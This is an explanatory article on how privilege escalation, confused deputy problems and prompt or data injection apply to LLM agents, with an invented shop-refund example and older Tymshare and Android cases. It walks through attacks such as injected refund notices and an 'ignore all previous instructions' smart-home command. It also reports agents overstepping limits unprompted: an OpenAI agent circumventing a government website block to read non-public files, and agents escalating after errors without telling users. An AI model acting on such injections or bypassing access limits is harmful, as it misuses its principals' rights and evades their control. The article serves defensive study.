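# Privilege escalation in LLM agents through misleading instructions, compared with tool misuse and identity abuse

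## Background: agents, permissions and injected instructions

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access or rights beyond those a system has granted. In the classic case, someone with an ordinary account on a shared machine exploits a software bug to gain the administrator's rights. Large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) now operate mailboxes, databases and payment systems, where something similar can happen without such a bug. An attacker writes a text, an LLM agent reads it while doing its work, and the agent then does something the attacker had no permission to do.

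Security specialists have several names for such an event: privilege escalation, tool misuse (using a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended), identity abuse (exploiting credentials or trust that belong to someone else), goal hijacking (redirecting what the agent is trying to achieve) and confused deputy (a program led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them). These names often refer to the same event. To sort them out, one needs to know how an agent works and some older vocabulary that computer scientists developed for shared machines.

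### How an agent works

An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, which are software functions that do things such as search the web, open a file or send a message. Ordinary software called the harness sits between the model and the tools. It passes on the model's requests, holds the passwords and keys, and applies any approval rules the developer has set.

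Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the loop that connects these parts. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with a description and the required input format for each. If the model needs a tool, it replies with the tool's name and a set of structured arguments. The application runs the operation with those arguments and sends the output back to the model, along with the whole conversation so far. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model receives each tool's description and results but never its code, and it never runs the tool itself. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code instead of the developer's application.

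An LLM agent can use the result of one tool call in the next. In a sample conversation in Anthropic's documentation, the model calls a tool to find the user's location, receives "San Francisco, CA", and passes that result to a weather tool. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent Codex, that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. With that many calls, a person is unlikely to read each one as it happens.

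The model in an agent can only output requests for actions, so ordinary software could block any harmful action instead of executing it. Whether that software has enough information to do so depends on the text the model has processed.

### Instructions and data in one stream

According to Bolin, the prompt for Codex starts as a list of items that includes general instructions, tool definitions, a note on the user's working folder, and the user's request. The model takes its input as tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, so the whole list becomes a single sequence. After each tool call, the harness appends the output to the sequence and submits it all again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A file that the agent has just opened is therefore in the same sequence as the request that led the agent to open it.

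The items in an agent's context carry labels. In OpenAI's interface, each item of the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give to the content. In Anthropic's interface, a tool's output comes back inside a message with the user's role, in a block that marks it as a result. But these labels are also input to the model, and they don't stop it from acting on the text they label. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that every token of the input can contribute to the output, so anything in the agent's context may influence its next action. Conventional computers, by contrast, can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that bytes an attacker supplies as data cannot run as instructions. Agents have no such separation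 between prompt and data, and Kim and colleagues consider this the root cause of prompt injection.

The Codex prompt includes a message describing the sandbox, the confined environment in which the agent's shell commands run. The message lists which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first. It only describes these permissions, and the sandbox itself is separate software. An injected sentence that contradicts the message may therefore change the model's requests, but it does not change the sandbox. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

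Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct when the attacker types the text as a user of the system, and indirect when the text is in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, makes the same distinction and gives an example of indirect injection. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The attacker has added a line to a project's README file telling the AI to download and execute a program. The assistant reads the file and, unless something stops it, runs the program. This attacker need not be a user of the assistant, so the survey treats the "malicious content provider" as a separate adversary from the outsider who types prompts.

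Direct injection can also cross a boundary between users if one agent serves several people with different rights. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a smart-home agent that served owners and guests and had tools for leaving messages and opening the front door. They combined an owner's harmless request to read guests' messages with an attacker's command to ignore all previous instructions and open the door. The attack remained highly feasible even against a defence that fine-tunes the model to resist injection. But the term "direct injection" describes only how the text reaches the model, and many direct injections don't affect anyone's rights. For example, a user who persuades a chatbot to break its content rules has injected a prompt but may have gained no access to anything.

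The attacker's text need not contain a command to the agent either. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from what they call data injection, where the attacker supplies false information and the agent acts on it while trying to be helpful. Suppose a user asks the agent to look up how to install a program and then install it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository, and the guide lists commands that fetch and run the attacker's script. The guide looks like an ordinary one written for people, so a filter that looks for orders addressed to an AI would have little to detect. In a milder case, the user asks the agent to summarise the day's news and email it to someone, and the agent includes a phishing link from a doctored article. The agent has called exactly the tools that the user had in mind, but with content that the attacker chose. The wider term "misleading instruction"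 means any text that leads an agent to an action its rightful principal did not want, so it covers these cases as well as injected commands.

### The vocabulary of access control

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose terms are still in use, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as the unit of accountability. For example, Alice, Bob and an administrator might share a computer in a university department, each with an account. Alice's account is a principal because the system attaches her rights to it and logs her actions under it. A permission is a particular form of allowed access. Alice may have permission to read the file of exam marks but not to write to it.

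Authority is a broader notion than permission. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can bring about, including those it brings about through other programs. If Bob has no permission to read a file of marks, but Alice sends him copies whenever he asks, then Bob has authority to read it. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to send him messages, and just as much on her behaviour. If Bob tricks her into sending the copies, Alice is a confused deputy, like the misled compiler in Norm Hardy's original story. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both permission and authority in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

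An administrator can look up permissions in the system's tables. Authority is harder to establish, because the tables don't record what Alice will do. From the permissions alone, the administrator can conclude only that Bob cannot reach the file or that he might. A more definite answer requires knowing how everyone on the path between Bob and the file will behave. If an agent takes Alice's place, its next action may depend on any text in its context. Its behaviour is therefore hard to predict, and a cautious administrator will usually have to assume that Bob might reach the file.

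Under the principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder formulate it, every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job. *Access Control and Authorization*, course notes from Portland State University, adds that a subject should hold a right only for as long as it needs it. Ordinary computers fall well short of this. Miller and Shapiro observe that when Alice plays solitaire, the game needs only to draw in its window and perhaps save a score, but it runs with all of her rights and could read her mail. They also find it unclear whether the principle requires the least permission or the least authority, and they think the difference is enormous.

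They illustrate a better design by comparing two Unix commands. The copy command `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must run with permission to open any file the user could have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat`, which needs access to nothing else. Agents mostly resemble `cp`. Kim and colleagues write that a current agent, by default, operates as a single principal with full access to all its tools and data, and can call any tool at any time.

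Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. On a shared computer, if the owner of a file withdraws Alice's permission at noon, her attempt to open it at one o'clock fails, even though the system let her open it that morning. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system must therefore have a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. This is hard to achieve in an agent, because the harness can identify the agent as the source of a request, but the request does not show whether the user's words or a stranger's prompted it.

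Privilege escalation is usually classified as vertical or horizontal. It is vertical when Bob, an ordinary user, obtains the administrator's rights, and horizontal when he gets into the mailbox of Alice, another ordinary user. Ji and colleagues describe both as the result of bugs in programs or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, a guide from a software security foundation, covers another route: it tells testers to verify that users cannot change their own privileges or roles inside an application. How to apply the term "privilege escalation" to an agent is disputed, since the system may permit each call that a misled agent makes.

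### An invented example

The following case is invented so that the competing terms can be applied to the same facts. An online shop runs a customer-support agent with four tools, which let it read mail sent to the support address, look up customer records, send mail, and issue refunds. The shop has given the agent its own account, which makes the agent a principal, with a permission for each tool. The attacker can only send email to the support address, as anyone can. He has no account on the shop's systems and cannot alter the model, the harness or the tools.

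An attacker emails a shop to complain about a parcel. Below the complaint he adds a paragraph, worded like a notice from the shop's accounts department, stating that a 400-euro refund to his account has been approved and is due today. The harness starts the shop's support agent on the new email. The model requests the mail-reading tool, the harness runs it, and the email is added to the model's context after the shop's own instructions. If the model treats the notice as true, it next requests the refund tool, with the attacker's account number and the amount as arguments. The harness finds that the agent has permission to issue refunds and executes the request, and the shop's log records a refund issued by the support agent.

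This is an indirect injection, because the text arrives as the result of a tool call. Had the shop put the same agent behind a chat window and the attacker typed the paragraph there, it would have been a direct one. What the agent does next can vary with the wording of the email and with the way the shop has set up its systems:

- (A) The agent refunds the attacker's account, as just described.
- (B) The agent looks up other customers' records and mails them to the attacker.
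- (C) The agent reveals an access token, a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of the holder's rights, and the attacker then uses the token himself.
- (D) The agent widens its own permissions.
- (E) The agent has no refund tool, and asks a finance agent that has one to issue the refund.

Variants A and B require only the four tools. Variant C assumes that a token appears in text the agent can read, such as a technician's note on a customer's record. Variant D assumes that the agent can access the settings where the shop records the agent's permissions. Variant E requires the shop to have divided the work between a support agent and a finance agent that exchange messages, and the finance agent to act on the support agent's messages.

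## Three definitions of privilege escalation for an agent

In variant A of the shop example, the support agent pays a stranger 400 euros, but nobody's permissions change. Researchers would disagree about whether this is privilege escalation, because some use the term for a gain of permission, others for the use of borrowed authority, and others for any excess over what the user's task needs.

### Permission gain

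In the classic sense, privilege escalation happens when a principal gains a permission that nobody entitled to grant it has granted. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, uses roughly this sense in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), a Japanese introduction to the catalogue, the "privilege escalation" heading covers techniques for obtaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, commonly through weaknesses, misconfigurations or vulnerabilities. The examples range from root access, the highest level on a Unix machine, to a user account that can reach a particular system or perform a particular function.

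Applying this definition means comparing what a principal can do itself before and after the event. If Bob steals Alice's password, the permission tables don't change, but the mail server now accepts his requests as hers and he can open her mailbox himself. Security specialists have long counted this as horizontal escalation, so "having a permission" must include being able to exercise it under someone else's name. If Bob instead persuades Alice to forward her mail, he gains authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense but no permission, so this is not privilege escalation under the definition.

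### Borrowed authority

Kim and colleagues define privilege escalation by comparing what an attacker could do himself with what he gets an agent to do. Their attacker is an outsider who can place data where the agent's tools will find it. The victim is the user, who has let the agent act with the user's rights. The attacker escalates his privileges if he gains unauthorised access to the user's private data or gets the agent to perform actions that require the user's permission. In one of their examples, the attacker runs a website and has no access to the user's computer. The user asks for a summary of recent news, and the agent retrieves a page from that site containing a hidden instruction to delete all the user's files. If the agent runs the command, the attacker has used the user's shell without having an account on the machine.

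The definition covers both injected instructions and false data. Kim and colleagues compare prompt injection to code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's code. They compare data injection to data-only attacks on ordinary software, where the attacker corrupts the values a program uses without changing its code.

Data injection can take two forms. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted data ends up in a tool's arguments or in the agent's final answer, as with the phishing link in the emailed news summary. In an unsafe control flow, untrusted data determines which action the agent takes next. With the fake installation guide, for example, the agent turns the attacker's data into instructions because the user asked it to follow a guide. In both cases, the attacker controls an operation that needed the user's rights.

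Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a formal version of this idea. An action *a*, which an agent carries out at time *t* in a run *e*, escalates privilege if and only if

∃ u ∈ I_sem(e, a) such that ¬P_t(u, a)

Here I_sem(e, a) is the set of principals whose information influenced action *a*, and P_t(u, a) means that the access-control system permits principal *u* to perform *a* at time *t*. The action escalates privileges if at least one of the principals who influenced it lacks permission for it. An attacker who only gets the agent to do what he is already permitted to do has not escalated privileges, even if he used an injection.

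By this test, who wrote a text matters more than its wording. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt imagine two runs in which the agent reads the same document and receives the same request, but the document's author has permission for the resulting action in only one. The model receives identical tokens in both runs, so no filter that examines only those tokens can identify which run contains an escalation.

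The formula also does not require an attacker. In their main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report by her colleague Ben. If Ben has no permission to update customer records, the update is an escalation, even if his report is accurate and Ava wanted this result. Kim and colleagues' definition would not cover this case because there is no attack.

### Excess over the task

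The third definition starts from the user's request. Ji and colleagues call an agent's action a privilege escalation if it goes beyond what the user's intended task minimally requires. To state this precisely, they model a system as a set of users, agents, tools and databases that exchange two kinds of action. Response actions (the set E) bring something to an agent:

- e_q = (u, q, a): user *u* puts query *q* to agent *a*;
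- e_tr = (t, a, res): tool *t* returns the result *res* to agent *a*;
- e_RAG = (d, a, ret): database *d* returns the passage *ret* to agent *a*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages relevant to a query and adds them to the model's context.

Invocation actions (the set Θ) are what agents do:

- τ_at = (a, t, args): agent *a* calls tool *t* with the arguments *args*;
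- τ_aa = (a₁, a₂, msg): agent *a₁* sends the message *msg* to agent *a₂*.

An agent is then a function that takes its current context and some response actions, and returns a set of invocation actions together with a reply in ordinary language. A round of execution is a sequence of states S_0, S_1, ..., S_n. It normally starts with a single user query and ends when no agent generates a new invocation. For each state S_i, 𝒯_i collects the sets T_a of invocation actions that each agent *a* has generated. Finally, T_q ⊆ Θ is the minimal set of invocation actions required to resolve the query *q*. Their Definition 4 says that privilege escalation occurs if

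∃ S_i, a ∈ A, τ_a ∈ T_a ∈ 𝒯_i : τ_a ∉ T_q

where A is the set of agents. In words, at some point in the round some agent makes a tool call or sends a message, τ_a, that is not in the minimal set for the query. Arguments are part of the action, so a 400-euro refund to a customer and a 400-euro refund to the attacker are different members of Θ.

Ji and colleagues add three assumptions to limit the scope of their work:

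1. The tools come from a trusted software kit.
2. Agents do not escalate privileges unless adversarial input from outside prompts them to.
3. In a single-agent system the agent is trustworthy, while in a multi-agent system some third-party agents may have untrusted system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives to a model).

Their adversary knows the system's architecture and tools but cannot change the model's weights or interfere directly with a running agent. By going through the five types of action in the model and asking how he could influence each, they arrive at five attack vectors:

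1. direct prompt injection in a user's query (e_q);
2. indirect prompt injection through a tool's result (e_tr);
3. injection through a database, or RAG poisoning (e_RAG);
4. instructions in a message from one agent to another (τ_aa), which they call confused deputy attacks;
5. unauthorised tool calls by unverified third-party agents (τ_at).

*SkillScope* (2026), a study of skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load), uses a related notion, "task-conditioned over-privilege". An action is over-privileged in this sense if its operation, data source, destination or side effects fall outside the authority that the user's current prompt conveys. The same action by the same skill can therefore be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

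The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports another kind, "harness privilege escalation", in which a piece of text gains a higher instruction role than its source should have. This use of the term has little to do with anyone's rights.

### The five variants of the shop example

Definition 4 needs a query, but the shop's support agent is started by an incoming email, not by a user typing a query. In the table below, *q* is the shop's standing instruction to answer customers' mail and pay the refunds that the shop has approved. If *q* were the attacker's email, the query would require the refund, and variant A would involve no escalation.

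| Variant | Permission gain | Borrowed authority | Excess over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent refunds the attacker | No. Everyone's permissions stay the same | Yes. The attacker cannot issue refunds | Yes. The shop never approved this refund |
| B: agent mails him other customers' records | No. He has copies but still cannot query the database | Yes. He cannot look up records | Yes. His complaint requires neither the lookups nor the mail |
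| C: agent sends him a token, which he then uses | Yes, once he has the token | Yes, when the agent sends it | Yes for the sending. His own use of the token is outside the definition |
| D: agent widens its own permissions | Yes. The agent gains them | Yes. He cannot change the settings | Yes. Answering mail does not require it |
| E: finance agent issues the refund on request | No. Both agents keep the permissions they had | Yes. He cannot issue refunds | Yes, from the support agent's message onwards |

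Only permission gain separates A, B and E from C and D. The difference matters to the shop because, after C and D, someone holds rights that outlast the event, and the shop must revoke the token or restore the old settings. After A, B and E, the shop has lost money or data but has nothing to revoke. An administrator who looks only for changed permissions would therefore miss A, B and E.

In variant C, the definitions also apply at different moments. The agent's email containing the token is an invocation action outside T_q. When the attacker later presents the token to a server himself, he exercises rights he did not have before. This may be the more damaging step, but Definition 4 does not cover it because no agent acts.

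*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a separate term for cases like variant B, "semantic privilege escalation", which it defines as a sequence of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of authorisation. The support agent is allowed to look up records and send mail, so checking its permissions one call at a time finds nothing wrong. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the lookup alone is escalation, because T_q contains specific arguments and looking up an unrelated customer falls outside it. Their definition can be applied here only if someone can say which arguments the task required.

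The definitions based on borrowed authority and on excess over the task give the same answer for all five variants, because in each one the attacker has no right to do what he wants and the shop doesn't want it done. They give different answers when only one of these conditions holds.

### Where the definitions disagree

An honest customer writes to the shop about a broken lamp, the shop approves a refund, and the agent pays it. The refund is in T_q, so the third definition does not apply. But the customer has no permission to issue refunds and her email influenced the call, so the agent has escalated privilege by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's formula. To avoid this result, the shop would have to record a grant that lets customers obtain approved refunds. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define such grants, which they call delegation, but their system does not yet use them at runtime. Kim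 and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an attacker and unauthorised access, but applying their definition requires knowing which requests the agent is authorised to honour. Any service does things for people that they cannot do themselves, so using another's permissions cannot be enough for an escalation.

The third definition does not cover a guest who directly asks for something he isn't allowed to do. Suppose that only the owner of a smart home may open the front door, and a guest tells the home's agent to open it. T_q for this query contains the call to the door tool, and the agent makes no other call. Under Definition 4 there is no escalation, because nothing lies outside T_q, even though the guest got the agent to do something he had no right to do. Under the borrowed-authority definition, he has escalated. He has not gained a permission, unless the agent uses its other door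 tool, which grants a person lasting access.

This problem does not arise in Ji and colleagues' smart-home experiment, because the guest's command is appended to the owner's request to read messages, and the owner's request determines T_q. Yet they describe the guest as exploiting his limited permissions, so they presumably want to count the plain request as privilege escalation too. Their model records which user issued a query, but Definition 4 does not use this information and has no term for what that user may do. Limiting T_q to actions that the user has the right to request could fix this, but the definition would then need an access-control table as well as a task.

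In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people asked agents they did not own to run shell commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious, such as one to transfer their own configuration files.

A superfluous search has the opposite problem. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, and the agent fetches the forecast and then also searches the web for local festivals. No outsider has influenced the agent and nobody has gained a permission, but the search is outside T_q, so Definition 4, read literally, counts it as privilege escalation. Such errors are frequent. Ji and colleagues ran an unprotected agent on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool tasks with no attacker, and between 63 and 79 per cent of its calls and arguments matched the reference solutions, depending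 on how many tools a task involved. Some mismatches are missing calls rather than extra ones, but if the reference solutions were used as T_q, many ordinary mistakes would still count as escalations.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each tool *t* a privilege level p(t). An agent's choice of tool t_h is over-privileged if some tool t_ℓ would also do the job, the agent has not yet ruled it out, and p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h). A needless web search is wasteful, but it is over-privileged only if an adequate tool has a lower privilege level. Definition 4 does not order tools by privilege. If a narrow calendar tool and a tool with access to the whole office account could each answer a question in one call, counting calls does not show which one belongs in T_q. Ji and colleagues do mention "least privilege" in their informal statement of the idea, which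 would favour the calendar tool.

False data can cause an escalation under all three definitions. In another of Ji and colleagues' tests, the owner says, "Grant access to my daughter, her ID is available in the recent message." An attacker has added his own ID to that message, and the agent grants him access to the door. The attack text also told the agent to forget all previous information. If the attacker had only written the wrong ID, the agent would still call the two tools the owner had in mind, in the right order, but with a different argument. That difference is enough for Definition 4 if T_q follows the owner's intention. If T_q follows her literal query, which asks for whatever ID the message contains, the attacker's ID is the correct argument. The attack would also meet the other two definitions, because the attacker would use the owner's authority to grant access and gain permission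 to open the door.

Definition 4 is harder to apply to the emailed news summary. Many different summaries would satisfy the user, so there is no single minimal email to compare with the one containing the phishing link. Kim and colleagues only have to check whether an outsider's data reached an email that the outsider could not have sent from the user's account.

A jailbreak that yields only text is not an escalation under any of the definitions, as long as the text reveals nothing that the user may not see. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules and, for example, write malicious code. The user gains no permissions and does not act with anyone else's rights. In Ji and colleagues' model, the reply is a separate output from the invocation actions, so it cannot be a member of Θ. MITRE makes a similar distinction in *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in its attack catalogue. A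 jailbreak counts as "defense evasion" when the attacker uses it to extract information or harmful content, and as "privilege escalation" when the attacker uses it to invoke tools or perform actions.

Excluding replies misses disclosures in which the text does contain a secret. Suppose the shop puts its agent behind a chat window. The agent legitimately reads a customer's record with a technician's note on it, and the attacker then persuades it to print the token from that note. No tool call transmits the token, so Definition 4 does not cover the disclosure. Kim and colleagues' definition does, because the attacker has obtained private data. They also treat the final answer as a privileged operation, because an outsider has no right to control what the user reads. A phishing link in an agent's answer is therefore an escalation under their definition, but can't be one under Ji and colleagues'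 definition.

### The minimal set and the oracle

The most obvious objection to the third definition is that nobody has a list of the actions in T_q. Ji and colleagues concede that T_q is often unknown in advance, which makes defence difficult. They describe it as "oracle-defined", an oracle being an imagined source of correct answers that need not explain how to find them. The harness cannot determine whether a refund is in T_q without information about whether the shop approved it. With a request such as "deal with my inbox", even the user may not have a definite set of actions in mind.

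The SEAgent paper keeps T_q in the definition, but its defence, SEAgent, enforces rules that do not mention it. SEAgent relies on labels that people assign to tools, agents and databases, for instance for how sensitive an operation is or whether a tool's output may contain unchecked external content. Its rules refer to the path that information has taken, and one of them blocks a call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if unchecked external content came before it. SEAgent also keeps each user's context separate, so a guest's words cannot enter the owner's session.

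These rules are closer to borrowed authority than to Definition 4, since they depend on where the influencing text came from. They are also looser than T_q in some cases and stricter in others. SEAgent would allow the superfluous search, because it allows whatever no rule forbids, but in a benign task it stopped an agent from recording health data after the agent had consulted Wikipedia.

A definition that relies on an oracle can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege also refers to what a job requires, and administrators apply it without an exact list. Such a definition can also help in judging an event afterwards, when it is clearer what the user wanted. In a controlled test, the designer can build tasks so that the privilege they require is known. Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege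 tools, all intended to be sufficient for the task. Two language models judged every tool independently, and a tool was kept only if both found it fully sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded cases where a lower-privilege tool fell short or the difference in privilege was unclear. This is a reasonable substitute for an oracle in a benchmark, but nobody prepares a live agent's requests this way.

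Borrowed authority is similarly difficult to check because it requires knowing who influenced an action. Any text in the context may have influenced it, and Kim and colleagues point out that measuring this influence usually requires inspecting the model's internals, which most commercial services do not permit. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt assume an accurate record of every input that influences the model. A cautious system can treat everyone whose text is in the context as an influence, but it will then class some harmless actions as escalations. Permission gain is the easiest of the three to check because an administrator can compare the permission tables before and after, although a stolen token will not appear there.

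### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Ji and colleagues' second assumption, that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them, does not hold for current agents. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation when an Australian government website blocked some of its requests for information. The agent got around the restriction, reached the systems behind the Medicare statistics portal, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI said its models had taken unintended actions.

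The agent obtained access that the website had denied it, which fits the classic sense of escalation. It is unclear whether the agent acquired a permission, for example by logging in as someone else, or found an unguarded route, because neither OpenAI nor the government has published the technical details. Kim and colleagues' definition does not cover the case because it requires an attacker, and there was none. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's formula could cover it if applied to the website's access rules, because the people who set the task influenced what the agent did and had no right to the non-public files.

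Controlled tests suggest that this was not an isolated case. Yang and colleagues gave eleven models a choice of higher- and lower-privilege tools and simulated temporary faults, such as connection errors, in the lower-privilege ones. Six models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30 per cent of cases while an adequate lower-privilege one was still untried. Rates ranged from below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Failures made this behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

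*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to ordinary errors such as missing files and denied permissions. In 64.9 per cent of 2,000 runs, the agents did something unsafe of at least medium severity, and in half of these cases they did not tell the user. A language model sorted the runs into categories that human experts had revised, including "agent privilege escalation". It found this category in 22 of 72 runs where an agent on GPT-5 had no permission to read the file it was asked to summarise. In that set-up, the agent's account could run commands with administrator rights without a password. An agent that did so gained no new permission, because its account already had that right, and no attacker borrowed the agent's permissions. Only the third definition could justify the label, and only if we drop its assumption that an adversary is present.

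However, dropping the assumption exposes a gap in T_q. If the figures OpenAI's agent was looking for existed only in the non-public files, then reading those files was necessary to resolve the query, and the break-in belonged to the minimal set. The fix for the guest's case, limiting T_q to actions the user has the right to request, would also work here. Some queries would then have no permissible solution, and an agent that receives such a query should stop and tell the user.

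## The confused deputy problem

In variant A, the attacker uses the support agent's permission to issue refunds. Something similar happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, when a user destroyed the company's billing records through a program that had more rights than he did. Hardy tells the story, with a few details changed, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls the program a confused deputy because it held rights from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

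### The compiler and the billing file

The program was a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run. It was in a system directory called SYSX, and users started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also name a file for the compiler to write its debugging output to. Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its programmers made the compiler record this in (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

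The same directory contained (SYSX)BILL, the file with the billing information. The accident then took four steps:

1. A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license, and opened the file.
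4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could not refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It also could not refuse every name in SYSX, since somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want the output in it. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would protect one sensitive file, and the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever another appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until they added the license, which had nothing to do with debugging.

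Hardy attributed the underlying fault to the compiler running with two sets of rights. It received the user's rights when he started it, and its license added the right to write in SYSX. The compiler needed the license only for the statistics and should have opened the debugging file with the user's rights, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which rights to use.

Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now ask to open (SYSX)BILL using only the user's rights, and the request would correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the new call did not cover rights over things other than files. The rules for opening a file had also become so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

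### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the general pattern, in which one party authorises an access and another designates its target. At Tymshare, the company authorised the compiler to write in SYSX, and the user designated (SYSX)BILL. The compiler's license was harmless as long as only its programmers chose the file, but it caused damage when the compiler used it to write to a file named by a user who could not write to that file himself.

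A system is prone to the confused deputy problem if it relies on what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, meaning rights that a program exercises without selecting them. ("Authority" here has the narrower sense of permission.) They compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter, so a visitor never has to indicate which entitlement he is relying on. In Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program.

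Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to one of his own files, which the compiler would use to write the output. A user who knew only the name (SYSX)BILL would have no capability to pass. Miller and colleagues consider open-file references in Unix, such as those the shell passes to `cat`, nearly equivalent to capabilities. Hardy and his colleagues built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle.

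Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy problem. If naming a resource always conveys the right to use it, a caller cannot name a resource it has no right to and rely on the deputy's authority. But Miller and colleagues point out that a deputy holding several capabilities can still go wrong if it tries each one until the request succeeds. The deputy has to keep track of what each capability is for, and no security model can stop people from writing a program that fails to do this.

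### Android apps as deputies

On Android phones, each app has its own permissions, but apps can send each other messages. *Privilege Escalation Attacks on Android* (Davi, Dmitrienko and colleagues, 2010) showed that an app without a permission could get an app with that permission to act for it. One example is a flaw, since repaired, in Android's own Phone app that let any other app place calls.

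In their own attack, a user installs a game that has permission to use the internet but not to send text messages. The attacker exploits a memory bug in the game to make it pass commands to a scripting app that has permission to send texts. The scripting app does not check its caller's permissions, so it sends messages to a number the attacker has chosen. Android left such checks to app developers, and Davi and colleagues note that most of them are not security experts.

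Felt, Wang and colleagues, in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), then looked for the problem in 872 apps. They found that 320 (37 per cent) had both permissions and a public interface that could expose them to such requests. They built working attacks on five of the 16 apps that came with every phone, using 15 vulnerabilities. For example, the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it certain messages, but it accepted the same messages from any other app.

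Felt and colleagues call this "a confused deputy attack or privilege escalation attack", as if the terms were interchangeable. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012) also classes confused deputy attacks as privilege escalation, along with collusion between apps. In a confused deputy attack, the requesting app uses another app's authority without gaining any permissions itself. Security researchers were therefore calling this privilege escalation well before Kim and colleagues applied the term to LLM agents.

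The defence that Felt and colleagues propose reduces the deputy's permissions. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D at time *t*, the system leaves D only the permissions that both of them hold:

P_t(D) = P_{t−1}(D) ∩ P_{t−1}(R)

The defense that Felt and colleagues chose prevents an app without permission to send texts from getting a deputy to send one. They also considered capabilities, but decided against them because a badly written deputy could use its own capability where it should use the requester's.

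Their rule would not suit the shop, because an email from a stranger would cut the agent's permissions down to the stranger's, and the agent could not issue refunds even to honest customers who write in. The rule also makes an exception for replies: an app that asks another app for information keeps its full permissions when the answer arrives, because otherwise many apps would stop working. Felt and colleagues accept that a malicious answer could cause harm, but consider this uncommon. Indirect injections, however, usually reach an LLM agent through the answers to its own requests.

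### The support agent as a deputy

Variant A has the same parts as the older cases:

| | Tymshare's compiler | Android's Settings app | Variant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The Settings app | The support agent |
| Its permission | Write to any file in SYSX | Switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking | Issue refunds |
| What the permission is for | Recording statistics | Carrying out the phone owner's choices | Paying refunds the shop has approved |
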